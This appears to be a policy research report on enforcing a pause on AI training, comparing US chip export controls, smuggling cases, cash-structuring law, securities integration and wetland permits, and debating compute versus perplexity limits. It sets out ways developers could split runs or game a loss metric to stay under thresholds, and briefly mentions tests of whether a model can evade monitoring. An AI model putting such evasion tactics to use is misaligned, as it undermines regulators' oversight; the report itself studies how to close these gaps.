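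The Bureau has extended the rule several times. In December 2024, its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added versions for chip-making equipment and certain blacklisted companies. A month later, the AI Diffusion Rule widened the version for advanced chips to cover every destination. Morrison Foerster reports that the Bureau kept this worldwide scope when it repealed most of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026.

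In the best-known penalty under the foreign direct product rule, the Bureau fined Seagate $300 million in April 2023 for selling more than 7.4 million hard drives, worth about $1.1 billion, to Huawei, the blacklisted Chinese technology company. Seagate had argued that the rule did not cover its drives, and it kept selling them after its two main competitors had stopped. Even for a large company with good lawyers, a rule based on how a product was made is harder to apply than one based on what the product contains.

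For models, the equivalent is a rule based on lineage, such as Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal to extend a teacher model's duties to its students. The export rule covers direct products, so the law has to define how far down the chain "direct" goes, and a lineage rule would have to do the same. If it covered only models distilled directly from a large teacher, a developer could use a first student to teach a second, which would fall outside the rule. Covering all later generations would close that gap, but the rule would eventually reach most language models.

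Washington can enforce its rule because only a few companies make the equipment that advanced chip factories need. Teacher models with open weights have no such bottleneck, since anyone can already download them. A lineage rule would work better for new teacher models, at least while they stay inside monitored facilities.

### Chips built to fit under the limit

In October 2022 the Bureau restricted exports of AI chips to China if they reached two limits at once. One limit was a processing performance of 4,800, and the other was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Processing performance is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For the H100 this gives

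990 × 16 = 15,840

Counting in 8-bit arithmetic gives about the same result, since the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia had to lower only one. It sold Chinese customers the A800 and later the H800, which did AI arithmetic as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly. The table shows how the rules of October 2022 and October 2023 applied to the original and Chinese versions. Density in the table is processing performance per square millimetre of silicon.

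| Chip | Processing performance | Data exchange, GB/s | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Free | Licence |
| H100 | 15,840 | 900 | 19.5 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,840 | 400 | 19.5 | Free | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Free | Free |

A skilled team could do without the fast connections that the Bureau had restricted. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about eight weeks, after its engineers had arranged the work to reduce the effect of the slower connections. The limit had seemed sensible because large training runs depend on traffic between chips.

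In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) removed the limit on data exchange. Chips now needed a licence if their total processing performance reached 4,800, which covered the A800 and H800. Chips below that level needed one if their total processing performance reached 1,600 and their performance density reached 5.92.

The Bureau added density partly to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with many small ones. Suppose a manufacturer divides a design with a performance of 16,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres into ten chips. Each chip has a performance of 1,600, a third of the main limit, but an area of only 80 square millimetres, so its density is still 20 and it still needs a licence. A buyer could avoid the licence requirement by using chips below 1,600, but would have to connect more than ten of them to match the original.

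Limits on FLOP per run lack this property, because splitting a run into two equal runs halves the FLOP in each. The nearest equivalent for training is a test of the finished model, which gives the same result whether the developer trained it in one run or fifty.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, also stayed just below the new limits. The rule has a lower tier for chips with a total of 2,400 and a density of 1.6, or a total of 1,600 and a density of 3.2. The H20's total of 2,368 is just too low for the first test, and its density of 2.9 is just too low for the second. It does AI arithmetic at 15 percent of the H100's speed but has faster memory, which makes it better suited to running models than to training them. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20, and the company warned of losses of up to $5.5 billion.

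All of these designs were legal when Nvidia introduced them, but they differ in how much the buyer gave up. A laboratory using H800s lost little, so the 2022 limit largely failed. With H20s, it lost 85 percent of the arithmetic performance, so the 2023 limit restricted training even though Nvidia had designed a product to fit under it. A limit can therefore work even when products cluster just below it, provided it measures something the buyer needs.

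AI developers can similarly shift effort towards whatever a training rule leaves out. A developer with a fixed amount of training compute can spend more on data, distil from a stronger model or use more compute for each answer the finished model gives. The Bureau's first attempt shows the risk of choosing a measure based on what currently seems to hold developers back, since they can look for ways around it.

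### The chip rules in late 2026

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced case-by-case review for some exports to China of chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. These exports still need individual licences. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. By AMD's published speed, the MI325X has a total processing performance of about 20,900, so officials seem this time to have set the limit to fit existing chips.

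Under the Bureau's policy, a chip qualifies only if customers in the United States could buy it when the rule appeared, and the applicant must explain any change in its specifications since launch. Nvidia therefore cannot design a new chip to fit the policy. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample that the laboratory selects. An equivalent rule for AI training would limit the class to methods that existed when the pause began and require somebody other than the developer to check the code.

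The rule also limits total volume, which no compute threshold does. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. Most limits apply to one shipment or one buyer, so the total they allow grows with the number of buyers. Because this limit covers all shipments of a product to China and Macau, adding buyers there doesn't raise it. A pause could similarly set a national cap on all unlicensed training and tighten the rules when developers approached it, provided they had to report such training.

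According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule on rented chips in overseas data centres requires exporters to get a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or certain other countries. The rule adds together the performance provided to all such customers, including by linked data centres, which are sites networked to share resources and balance workloads "as a unified whole".

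Twelve million units equal about 760 H100s. At the rates in the MIRI draft, that many chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days and perform roughly 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, so the threshold is generous for a pause. It is also unclear whether two data centres with different owners count as linked if a customer's own software connects them for a single training run, since the operators might not know about the connection. A rule for a pause would need to count each customer's total use across all sites.

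On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster published advice that operators with several sites check whether the Bureau might count those sites together, and consider separating the affected customers' computing from the rest. This is normal legal advice and may make compliance easier, but it also shows how quickly companies come to organize their business around a definition of "linked".

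The rule also covers later changes of use. If a data centre bought chips for permitted customers and later wants to provide more than the threshold to affected ones, it then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. The carve-outs in the MIRI draft could use a similar clause, requiring a new decision when a developer repurposes a model trained for medicine.

### Companies that buy for somebody else

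American sanctions barred Huawei from ordering advanced chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's leading chips. According to a Reuters report summarized by TechSpot, Huawei gave its designs to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which passed them on to TSMC as a customer. TSMC manufactured the chips, apparently without realizing they were for Huawei.

Investigators discovered the arrangement after the research company TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a chip that TSMC had made. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, but a great many chips had already been delivered to China. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which government officials told that TSMC had made more than two million of the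 main dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing.

If each die has about a third of an H100's computing power, two million dies equal more than 600,000 H100s. Losses in assembly would reduce this total, and the two million figure comes from unnamed officials. But even a tenth of the total could train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about three months.

The United States blacklisted Sophgo and other companies linked to it in January 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor*. In April the newspaper carried a Reuters report that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The law allows fines of up to twice the value of the transactions, so manufacturers have a strong reason to find out who their customers are.

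The Bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also introduced a presumption that advanced logic chips are restricted data-centre chips unless a trusted company designed them or the manufacturer can show otherwise. The manufacturer can, for example, have an approved packaging company confirm that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Morrison Foerster reports that the Bureau narrowed these options in November 2026, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based.

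This seems better than blacklisting Sophgo, because Huawei could find another go-between but would have more trouble hiding the number of transistors. A pause could use a similar presumption for large computing jobs. If a little-known company wanted to rent thousands of chips for several weeks, the data centre would treat the work as restricted training until the customer showed otherwise.

In a more recent case, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server manufacturer Super Micro Computer in March 2026 with conspiring to divert finished servers containing Nvidia chips to China. According to Fortune (2026), the servers were worth about $2.5 billion and went through an unnamed company in Southeast Asia. Fox News reported that prosecutors allege the group diverted $510 million worth in a few weeks of 2025. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro and the best known of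 the three, pleaded not guilty, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Prosecutors have not accused the company itself of wrongdoing.

On 8 December prosecutors added a fourth person, Shuwei Shao, to the indictment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the defendants acted partly on behalf of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that rents chips to Chinese customers, and its clients. Shao allegedly placed orders through his own companies to hide who the servers were for. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reported that the group also allegedly used dummy servers to pass American inspections after the real ones had left for China. No court has ruled on these allegations.

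If the allegations are true, this was concealment that the rules already prohibited, but its scale is still informative. Assuming $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $2.5 billion would buy 6,250 servers with 50,000 chips. Working together, with each running at an H100's speed, those chips could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in less than six hours. The dummy servers are also a warning for inspectors, because counting boxes would have given the right number, while running a computation on the machines would have revealed the dummies.

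### The 50 percent rule

Until 2025, blacklisting a company did not automatically restrict its subsidiaries. Because a subsidiary is a separate legal entity, an exporter could often sell to one that the Bureau hadn't listed by name. A blacklisted company could also set up new subsidiaries faster than officials could list them. The parent with four subsidiaries used the same weakness to multiply its yearly training allowance.

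The Bureau responded in September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule, usually known as the 50 percent rule. Any company at least half owned by one or more listed companies would fall under the same restrictions as its listed owners. Shares are added together, so a company owned 30 percent by one listed company and 25 percent by another would be covered at 55 percent. The rule also applies to indirect ownership. If a listed company owns 60 percent of a subsidiary and the subsidiary owns half of a third company, the third company would be restricted too, although multiplying the shares gives only 30 percent.

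Exporters who knew that a company had a listed owner would have to find out how large the owner's stake was, or apply for a licence if they couldn't. That is a heavy burden for a small exporter dealing with countries that keep ownership records private, but without this requirement, exporters would benefit from not asking about ownership.

The rule was in force for only six weeks before the United States suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, after trade talks with China. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. On the day it was published, Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that China would keep its own measures against 16 American entities suspended for another two months, to carry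 out what the two sides had agreed in trade talks. The matching periods suggest that the American extension was part of the same agreement. Six weeks is too short to judge whether the rule worked, but its suspension shows that governments may give up an aggregation rule as a concession in trade talks.

The suspension has a limited effect on AI chips because exporting them to a buyer with a Chinese parent still requires a licence, whether or not the parent is on a blacklist. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates this requirement.

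Ownership rules would probably have done little in the cases above. As far as the reporting shows, Sophgo was a go-between for Huawei, not a subsidiary, and prosecutors describe Shao's companies as Shao's own. A listed company could also avoid the 50 percent rule by keeping its share at 49 percent and leaving the rest to a friendly investor. The rule is still useful because it catches companies that expand through ordinary subsidiaries, which are easy to set up. To catch a front company, a regulator has to find out where the goods went or, in a pause, who ended up with the model.

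### Where the comparison breaks down

Some differences between exporting goods and training models make a pause easier to enforce than export controls, and others make it harder. One difficulty is that developers can copy weights. A chip is in only one place at a time, so officials can count chips, track them and sometimes take them apart. The 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3 take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, which fits on a portable drive. If a developer trains a prohibited model and sends a copy abroad, confiscating the original doesn't stop people from using the copy.

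The United States has almost no experience controlling model weights as goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The Bureau never enforced it, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule removed the entry for weights from the control list.

Export controls can also tolerate more leakage than a pause on AI training, because they are meant to keep a rival behind and can do that even if many chips get through. Two million smuggled dies are a serious failure, but Chinese companies still had fewer advanced chips than they wanted. A pause is meant to prevent anyone from building a dangerous system, and a single successful evasion could defeat it. The partial success of chip controls therefore doesn't show that equally leaky training limits would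 be good enough.

On the other hand, training takes much longer than smuggling. A crate of servers can cross a border in a day, but a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy 100,000 H100s for 58 days in buildings that need as much electricity as a city. Splitting the run among small clusters can hide the buildings, but the run then takes longer and involves more people who might reveal it. Customs officers rarely get another chance to stop a crate once it has crossed the border, whereas authorities can still stop a run halfway through, when the unfinished model is less capable than its developer hoped.

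Exporters also deal mainly with the law of one state. The US government wrote the November rule, put it into force on the day of publication and gave data centres that already served the affected customers 90 days to obtain a licence. A coalition running a pause could hardly act so fast. Under the MIRI draft, a new definition would face two possible vetoes, and each member would then have to apply it domestically. Since the Bureau took a year to deal with the A800 and H800 without needing anyone's permission, a coalition should expect to take longer to close gaps.

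A coalition would have help from the buyer's government, which Washington lacks. China's government did not share the aim of the American controls, so Huawei's suppliers had little to fear at home. If both countries had joined a pause, the buyer's government would also be looking for the front company, and it could inspect the company's offices, question its staff and read its accounts.

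## How can a rule count divided training as one?

Export law bans splitting an order to avoid a licence and also limits the yearly total, whatever the exporter intended. American banking, securities and environmental law each address the same problem by combining a numerical test with some test of purpose. A rule-maker can borrow from all three, but some of their solutions would fail for AI training because a model keeps what it learned in earlier runs.

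### Cash reports and the structuring offence

Banks in the United States must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. If a bank knows that several deposits on one business day come from the same person, or from people acting for that person, it must add them together, even across branches. But the count starts again the next day, and a bank can't add deposits it doesn't know about at other banks.

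Congress closed this gap in 1986 by making it a crime to structure transactions in order to evade the report. The offence is now in section 5324 of title 31 of the US Code. Under the Treasury's regulations, deposits can count as structuring even if they don't exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day.

In Ratzlaf v. United States (1994), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that prosecutors had to prove a defendant knew structuring was illegal. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 and came to pay with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report a large cash payment but could accept cashier's cheques, and it lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks. He bought cheques for less than $10,000 each, every one at a different bank. A jury convicted him, but the Court reversed the conviction because the penalty applied only to people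 who broke the law "willfully". The majority held that knowing about the reports and wanting to avoid them wasn't enough.

Congress removed the wilfulness requirement for structuring later that year. Prosecutors must still prove that a person knew about the reporting requirement and divided the cash to avoid it, but ignorance of the structuring law is no longer a defence.

During a pause, it would be easy to prove that a laboratory knew the limit if it planned five runs of 9.9 × 10^21 FLOP. It would be harder to prove that it divided the work to stay under the limit, since the laboratory can nearly always offer another reason, such as wanting to test the model before spending more.

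The easier offence also hurt people who had done little wrong. The Internal Revenue Service used it to seize the bank accounts of small businesses whose deposits looked divided. In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration found that the money came from legal sources in most of the cases it sampled, and Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. The reports exist to help the authorities find tax evasion and money laundering, and many of these owners had committed neither. A rule on training is better justified in adding up the parts, because the limit is meant to prevent the model that those parts produce.

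### When several share offerings become one

An American company that offers securities must register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), unless an exemption applies. Some exemptions cover small or private offerings, so a company might divide a large offering into several exempt ones. Treating these offerings as one is called integration.

In SEC v. Murphy (1980), a company called Intertie sold cable television systems to about thirty limited partnerships, which raised roughly $7.5 million from 400 investors. Stephen Murphy, who designed the scheme, argued that each partnership had made its own small private offering. A federal appeals court integrated the offerings, meaning it counted them as one. It treated Intertie as the issuer behind all thirty because the investors' success depended on Intertie, regardless of who formally owned the partnerships.

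The court used five factors that the SEC had published in 1962: whether the offerings belonged to a single plan of financing, involved the same class of security, took place at about the same time, brought in the same type of payment and served the same general purpose. No factor was decisive, so a company could struggle to predict whether its offerings would count as one.

The SEC's current Rule 152, in force since 2021, is easier to apply. Offerings more than 30 days apart generally count as separate. If they are closer together, the company must show that each one qualifies for an exemption. Neither provision protects a plan to evade registration, even if every step technically complies with the rule.

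A fixed waiting period would achieve little in a training rule, although it benefits honest companies. A laboratory that rotated sixteen H100s among six models, with 7.3 days for each run, would return to each model after a gap of 36 days without ever leaving the chips idle. A test of whether each run qualifies by itself would be even less useful, because every piece of a divided run would qualify.

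### Wetlands and the single and complete project

Builders who want to fill a wetland or stream in the United States usually need a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. For routine work, the Corps issues nationwide permits, each of which authorizes a class of activity, such as building houses or laying pipes, for at most five years. Congress allows these permits only for activities that do minimal environmental harm, both separately and cumulatively.

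Many nationwide permits let a builder destroy up to half an acre. This limit applies to a "single and complete project", and a builder can't use the same permit twice for one project. To decide whether two phases of a development are separate projects, the Corps asks whether each has independent utility, meaning the builder would build it even without the other. A phase that depends on another belongs to the same project, however long the builder waits between them.

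A builder may combine different nationwide permits on one project, but the total area destroyed can't exceed the largest limit among them. In one of the Corps's examples, a commercial development combines a permit that has a half-acre limit with a ditch-filling permit that has a one-acre limit. The development may destroy up to one acre in total, but no more than half an acre under the first permit. A pause with separate allowances for medical, driving and general-purpose training could similarly cap each model's total at the largest allowance it uses.

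Pipelines and other linear projects follow a different definition, which counts each crossing of water at a separate and distant place as a project. The half-acre limit therefore restricts a pipeline much less than a housing estate. The southern leg of the Keystone pipeline system ran for about 485 miles and crossed more than 2,000 waterways, so half an acre per crossing could in theory have allowed a loss of 1,000 acres. Actual losses are much smaller because burying a pipe usually disturbs a stream only temporarily. In Sierra Club v. Bostick (2015), a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to the Corps's approval of the pipeline under a nationwide permit.

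The Corps can also require an individual permit from a builder who has met every numerical limit if its engineers find that the cumulative effects of permitted activities are more than minimal. The rules for a pre-authorized class of training should include the same safeguard.

### Choices for a training class

| Choice | Cash reports | Securities | Nationwide permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A person's cash transactions | Offering | Single and complete project |
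| Time window | One business day | 30 days | None |
| Who counts together | Anyone acting for the same person | The issuer, including one behind several partnerships | One developer or an association of developers |
| Purpose test | Intent to evade the report | Plan to evade registration | None needed, but dependent phases count together |

A rule could total training by run, by model lineage or across a group of companies. A run is too easy to divide. A total for the whole group would cover a carmaker with fifty small, harmless models and could miss two unrelated companies working on the same large model. A total for the lineage is closest to what a pause should control, because it counts the training that went into a model.

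The lineage total should, however, include only the training that developers have added since the pause began. Many open models took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, so if that original training counted, every fine-tune of these models would already exceed the limit. Models trained from scratch should have a separate limit.

The Corps's test of independent utility supports the same unit. A developer can usually argue that the first run in a chain was worthwhile by itself because it produced a working model, but it can hardly argue this about the fourth run, which would make no sense without the weights from the third. An authority can use this test to link the runs without reading the developer's emails.

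A lineage total needs no time window or test of common control. Control still matters for deciding who must apply for the licence and who pays a fine. Murphy is a good precedent for holding the organizer responsible when it has no majority stake.

### Six fine-tunes under two drafts

Suppose an investor owns 60 percent of one company, Alder, and 45 percent of another, Birch. Over one year, the two companies fine-tune an open model from before the pause six times.

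| Run | Date | Company | Starts from | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 January | Alder | Open model | 4 × 10^21 |
| 2 | 10 February | Alder | Result of run 1 | 4 × 10^21 |
| 3 | 1 March | Birch | Result of run 2 | 4 × 10^21 |
| 4 | 1 July | Birch | Open model, for medical notes | 6 × 10^21 |
| 5 | 10 July | Alder | Open model, for customer service | 6 × 10^21 |
| 6 | 1 December | Alder | Result of run 3 | 3 × 10^21 |

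Under the MIRI draft, all six runs are free and nobody has to report them, because each is below 10^22 FLOP. A rule-maker might replace that provision with either of these clauses:

- **Numerical draft.** Before each run, the developer adds the planned computing to all the training since the pause began that produced the starting weights. If the total exceeds 10^22 FLOP, the run needs an individual licence.
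- **Purpose draft.** Runs count as one if the developers carried them out under a common plan, and together they may not exceed 10^22 FLOP without a licence. If companies with a common owner start runs within 90 days of each other, the authority presumes a common plan unless they show otherwise. For all other runs, the authority must prove it.

The numerical draft gives totals of 4, 8, 12, 6, 6 and 15 × 10^21 FLOP for runs 1 to 6. Runs 3 and 6 need a licence, and the other four can proceed without one. It makes no difference that Birch carried out run 3 or that Alder waited nine months before continuing the same model.

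Under the purpose draft, the authority presumes that runs 1 to 3 belong together, so run 3 needs a licence too. It also presumes that runs 4 and 5 share a plan, and their total of 1.2 × 10^22 is above the limit. Alder must therefore prove that a customer-service model is unrelated to Birch's medical one. It can probably do so, but only after some delay and legal fees. Run 6 needs no licence unless the authority finds evidence that the companies planned it with the earlier runs.

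If the companies had left 91 days between runs 1, 2 and 3, the presumption would no longer apply and the authority would need a memo or a witness, but the numerical result would stay the same. If Birch instead trained a fresh copy of the open model on answers from Alder's model, no weights would pass between the companies. The numerical draft would then start Birch's count at zero, but the purpose draft could still treat both runs as one project.

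### The clauses on dividing and rotating chips

The MIRI draft already has a purpose test, but only for hardware. It bans disaggregating or reassigning chips only if a state does so to escape monitoring. Its clause on rotating small stockpiles among sites bars a state from timing chip movements so that inspectors always find a lawful number.

These clauses bind governments, so the coalition doesn't have to prove anyone's state of mind to a jury, as prosecutors did in Ratzlaf. It can ask for an explanation or an inspection when chip movements look odd. Intent can still be hard to judge, because chips also move when owners repair them, sell them or change buildings, and two governments that distrust each other may interpret the same shipment very differently. Adding a numerical rule would help, such as a duty to register any chips that change sites more than once a year, whatever the reason.

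A matching clause for training could forbid states from dividing, sequencing or reassigning training runs to keep them below a threshold, or from letting anyone else do so. It would work best with a definition that adds up the compute used across a model's lineage. With a purpose clause alone, the coalition would have to argue about motives in a compute range where developers report nothing.

### The 30 percent margin

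Banks can count cash exactly, but developers usually estimate training compute, and the European Commission tolerates errors of 30 percent. A rule-maker who allowed the same margin in a pause could compensate by lowering the reporting limit from 10^22 to 10^22 / 1.3, or about 7.7 × 10^21. Then a developer who reported compute within that limit would stay within the real limit of 10^22 even if its estimate was off by the full margin. But a developer with exact records would lose 23 percent of its allowance because others count less precisely.

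Adding runs together reduces the margin of error only if the runs' errors are independent. If they are, a typical error of 30 percent on each of six equal runs falls to about 12 percent on the total (30 divided by the square root of 6). More likely, the developer makes the same mistake on every run, such as assuming the wrong utilization, and the total is off by the same percentage as each run.

The margin of error has a larger effect on a ratio, such as the one in the European one-third test. Suppose a company reports that its modification used 30 percent of the original model's training compute, and both compute figures can be off by 30 percent. The true share could be anywhere from 16 percent (0.3 × 0.7 / 1.3) to 56 percent (0.3 × 1.3 / 0.7).

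Rule-makers could avoid estimates by converting chip time to FLOP at a fixed rate. At the H100's 16-bit peak speed, 10^22 FLOP is about 2,800 chip-hours. A data centre can take the number of chip-hours from its booking records. This measure is crude, because a skilled team gets more training out of an hour than a less skilled one, but different accountants would get the same result.

### Bright lines or purpose tests?

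The main argument for a numerical rule is that people can follow it. A developer can add up its runs before starting the next one, and an authority can check the sum without investigating motives. That matters even more if a breach is a crime. The usual objection is that a precise line shows people exactly how far they can go. Nvidia, for example, designed chips for China to fall just within US export limits. Similarly, a rule that totals training across a model's lineage gives developers a reason to pass on knowledge through data rather than weights.

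A rule that sets a numerical limit on total compute also covers developers who aren't trying to evade it. Suppose a hospital updates a scan-reading model every week with 3 × 10^20 FLOP, continuing from the previous version. The total would cross 10^22 FLOP in the 34th week. The hospital could restart from the original model each time, but then it would have to repeat the earlier training or lose its benefits.

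A purpose test can adapt to tactics that nobody foresaw when writing the rule. It also seems more lenient toward the hospital, but the hospital plans to keep training the same model indefinitely, so a strict official could call its updates a single project. The hospital wouldn't know whether they counted as one until somebody decided the case. An investigation can also take longer than the training, so the authority might not prove a common plan until two years after the developer finished the model and other people copied it.

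The Commission's guidelines combine a compute threshold with exceptions to decide which models are general-purpose. The usual threshold is 10^23 FLOP for a model that generates language, images or video. But a model that took 10^24 FLOP and can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold is. Under a pause, an exception for narrow models would help the hospital, provided the authority confirmed in advance that it applied. The authority could adopt the Corps's practice for many nationwide permits, which generally lets a builder who has given complete notice start after 45 days if the Corps hasn't replied. Treating silence as approval would be too risky for any large training run.

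On balance, any developer whose total training compute passes the threshold should have to apply for a licence, whatever its purpose. It should be punished only if it meant to evade the rule, for example by dividing a run among companies to stay below the threshold. This works only if the licence requirements are reasonably light for small projects. The MIRI draft requires two foreign inspectors on site above 10^22 FLOP, which would be absurd for a hospital's weekly update.

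### Would a limit on capability avoid the problem?

With a limit on what the finished model can do, nobody would have to add runs together. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that comes close to this. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that companies should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm is the average penalty per token:

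log-perplexity = −(1/n) × sum over n tokens of log p(token)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is the same quantity as the test loss from which Pistillo and Villalobos derived their 15 percent limit, so lower is better. Companies would measure it after pre-training and before reinforcement learning.

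Companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

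Perplexity has an advantage over FLOP because it also reflects better algorithms and data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. A fixed FLOP limit would allow any part of that improvement that came from better methods, but a fixed perplexity limit would not. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. These models were below California's threshold, even though some of them advanced the frontier.

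Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan called pre-training loss (another name for log-perplexity) an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. The table gives Kaplan's figures as Faisal reports them, with capability scores from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

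| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and permitted o3, the stronger model. For the same reason, it would not restrict the six fine-tunes by Alder and Birch if they consisted of reinforcement learning. Kaplan also worries that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways.

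Kaplan's other objection, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarizes it, is that a company could avoid the limit at almost no cost by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing Z a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model's perplexity is infinite, although it could still be extremely capable.

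Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to see whether hidden abilities emerge. An auditor doing this would notice a missing letter, but Larsen and colleagues admit that it may be unclear what counts as gaming. For example, a company might have a good engineering reason to change how it divides text into tokens, or to train the model to predict several tokens at once. The auditor would then have to establish the company's motive, and the same requirement made structuring hard to prove.

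Comparing scores between companies is a smaller problem. OpenAI measured its models on its own code, and thezvi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that differences in data and tokens make the scores hard to compare or regulate. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test.

They still support the proposal. A limit on perplexity would slow development somewhat, and companies could amend it as people found ways around it. They would much prefer it with restrictions on algorithmic research, since otherwise companies would accumulate unused improvements and could catch up quickly once somebody broke or relaxed the limit. They also think today's pre-trained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a pause that used perplexity for pre-training would still have to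 add up the post-training.

Kaplan would measure more than loss. Faisal describes the alternative as a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the companies. This would cover the six fine-tunes if someone tested each resulting model. But most of these measurements come after training. That may be acceptable in a voluntary agreement among a few companies, since they can delay using a model that exceeds the limits. In a pause that also covers unmonitored clusters, a test after training could come too late, which is why Scher and colleagues chose to limit computing instead.

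## Can a regulator tell that separate runs belong together?

A rule that adds up all the training behind a model works only if the regulator knows which runs produced that model. Honest developers can tell the regulator. To catch the others, it needs evidence from the computers that did the training, from the finished models or from the people involved.

### Adding up a cloud customer's jobs

Seferis and Fist would get the evidence from cloud providers, the companies that rent out computing power. Their method rests on five assumptions:

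- Fewer than ten providers can host frontier training.
- Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and energy use without reading the customer's code or data.
- Providers verify who their customers are.
- Providers report large jobs, and the customers behind them, to each other or to a central body.
- Developers want to finish training a frontier model within about 18 months.

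Providers already collect most of these measurements for billing and maintenance. Sharing them is harder, because it would require cooperation between the United States, the EU and China.

The provider first classifies any job that a customer declares as training as such. It then compares every other job with thresholds for total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between machines. A job that reaches all three thresholds counts as training, and one that reaches only one or two counts as potential training. The provider ignores jobs below all three. Where the legal limit is 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a screening threshold of 10^24, so that the provider also notices the pieces of a split run.

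The provider then examines each customer's remaining jobs over every possible stretch of time. It adds together jobs that ran one after another, and jobs that ran side by side if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. If their total computation reaches the legal limit or their combined speed reaches the speed threshold, an inspector investigates. Seferis and Fist would set the speed threshold low enough that training a frontier model below it takes at least three or four years. At 10^18 operations per second, about the full 16-bit speed of 1,000 H100s, reaching a limit of 10^26 operations takes 3.2 years.

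Suppose a customer runs these six jobs and declares none of them as training.

| Job | Days | Operations | Operations per second | Exchanges data with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–60 | 3 × 10^25 | 5.8 × 10^18 | None |
| B | 61–120 | 3 × 10^25 | 5.8 × 10^18 | None |
| C | 121–180 | 3 × 10^25 | 5.8 × 10^18 | D |
| D | 121–180 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2.9 × 10^18 | C |
| E | 121–180 | 2 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^18 | None |
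| F | 1–30 | 5 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^17 | None |

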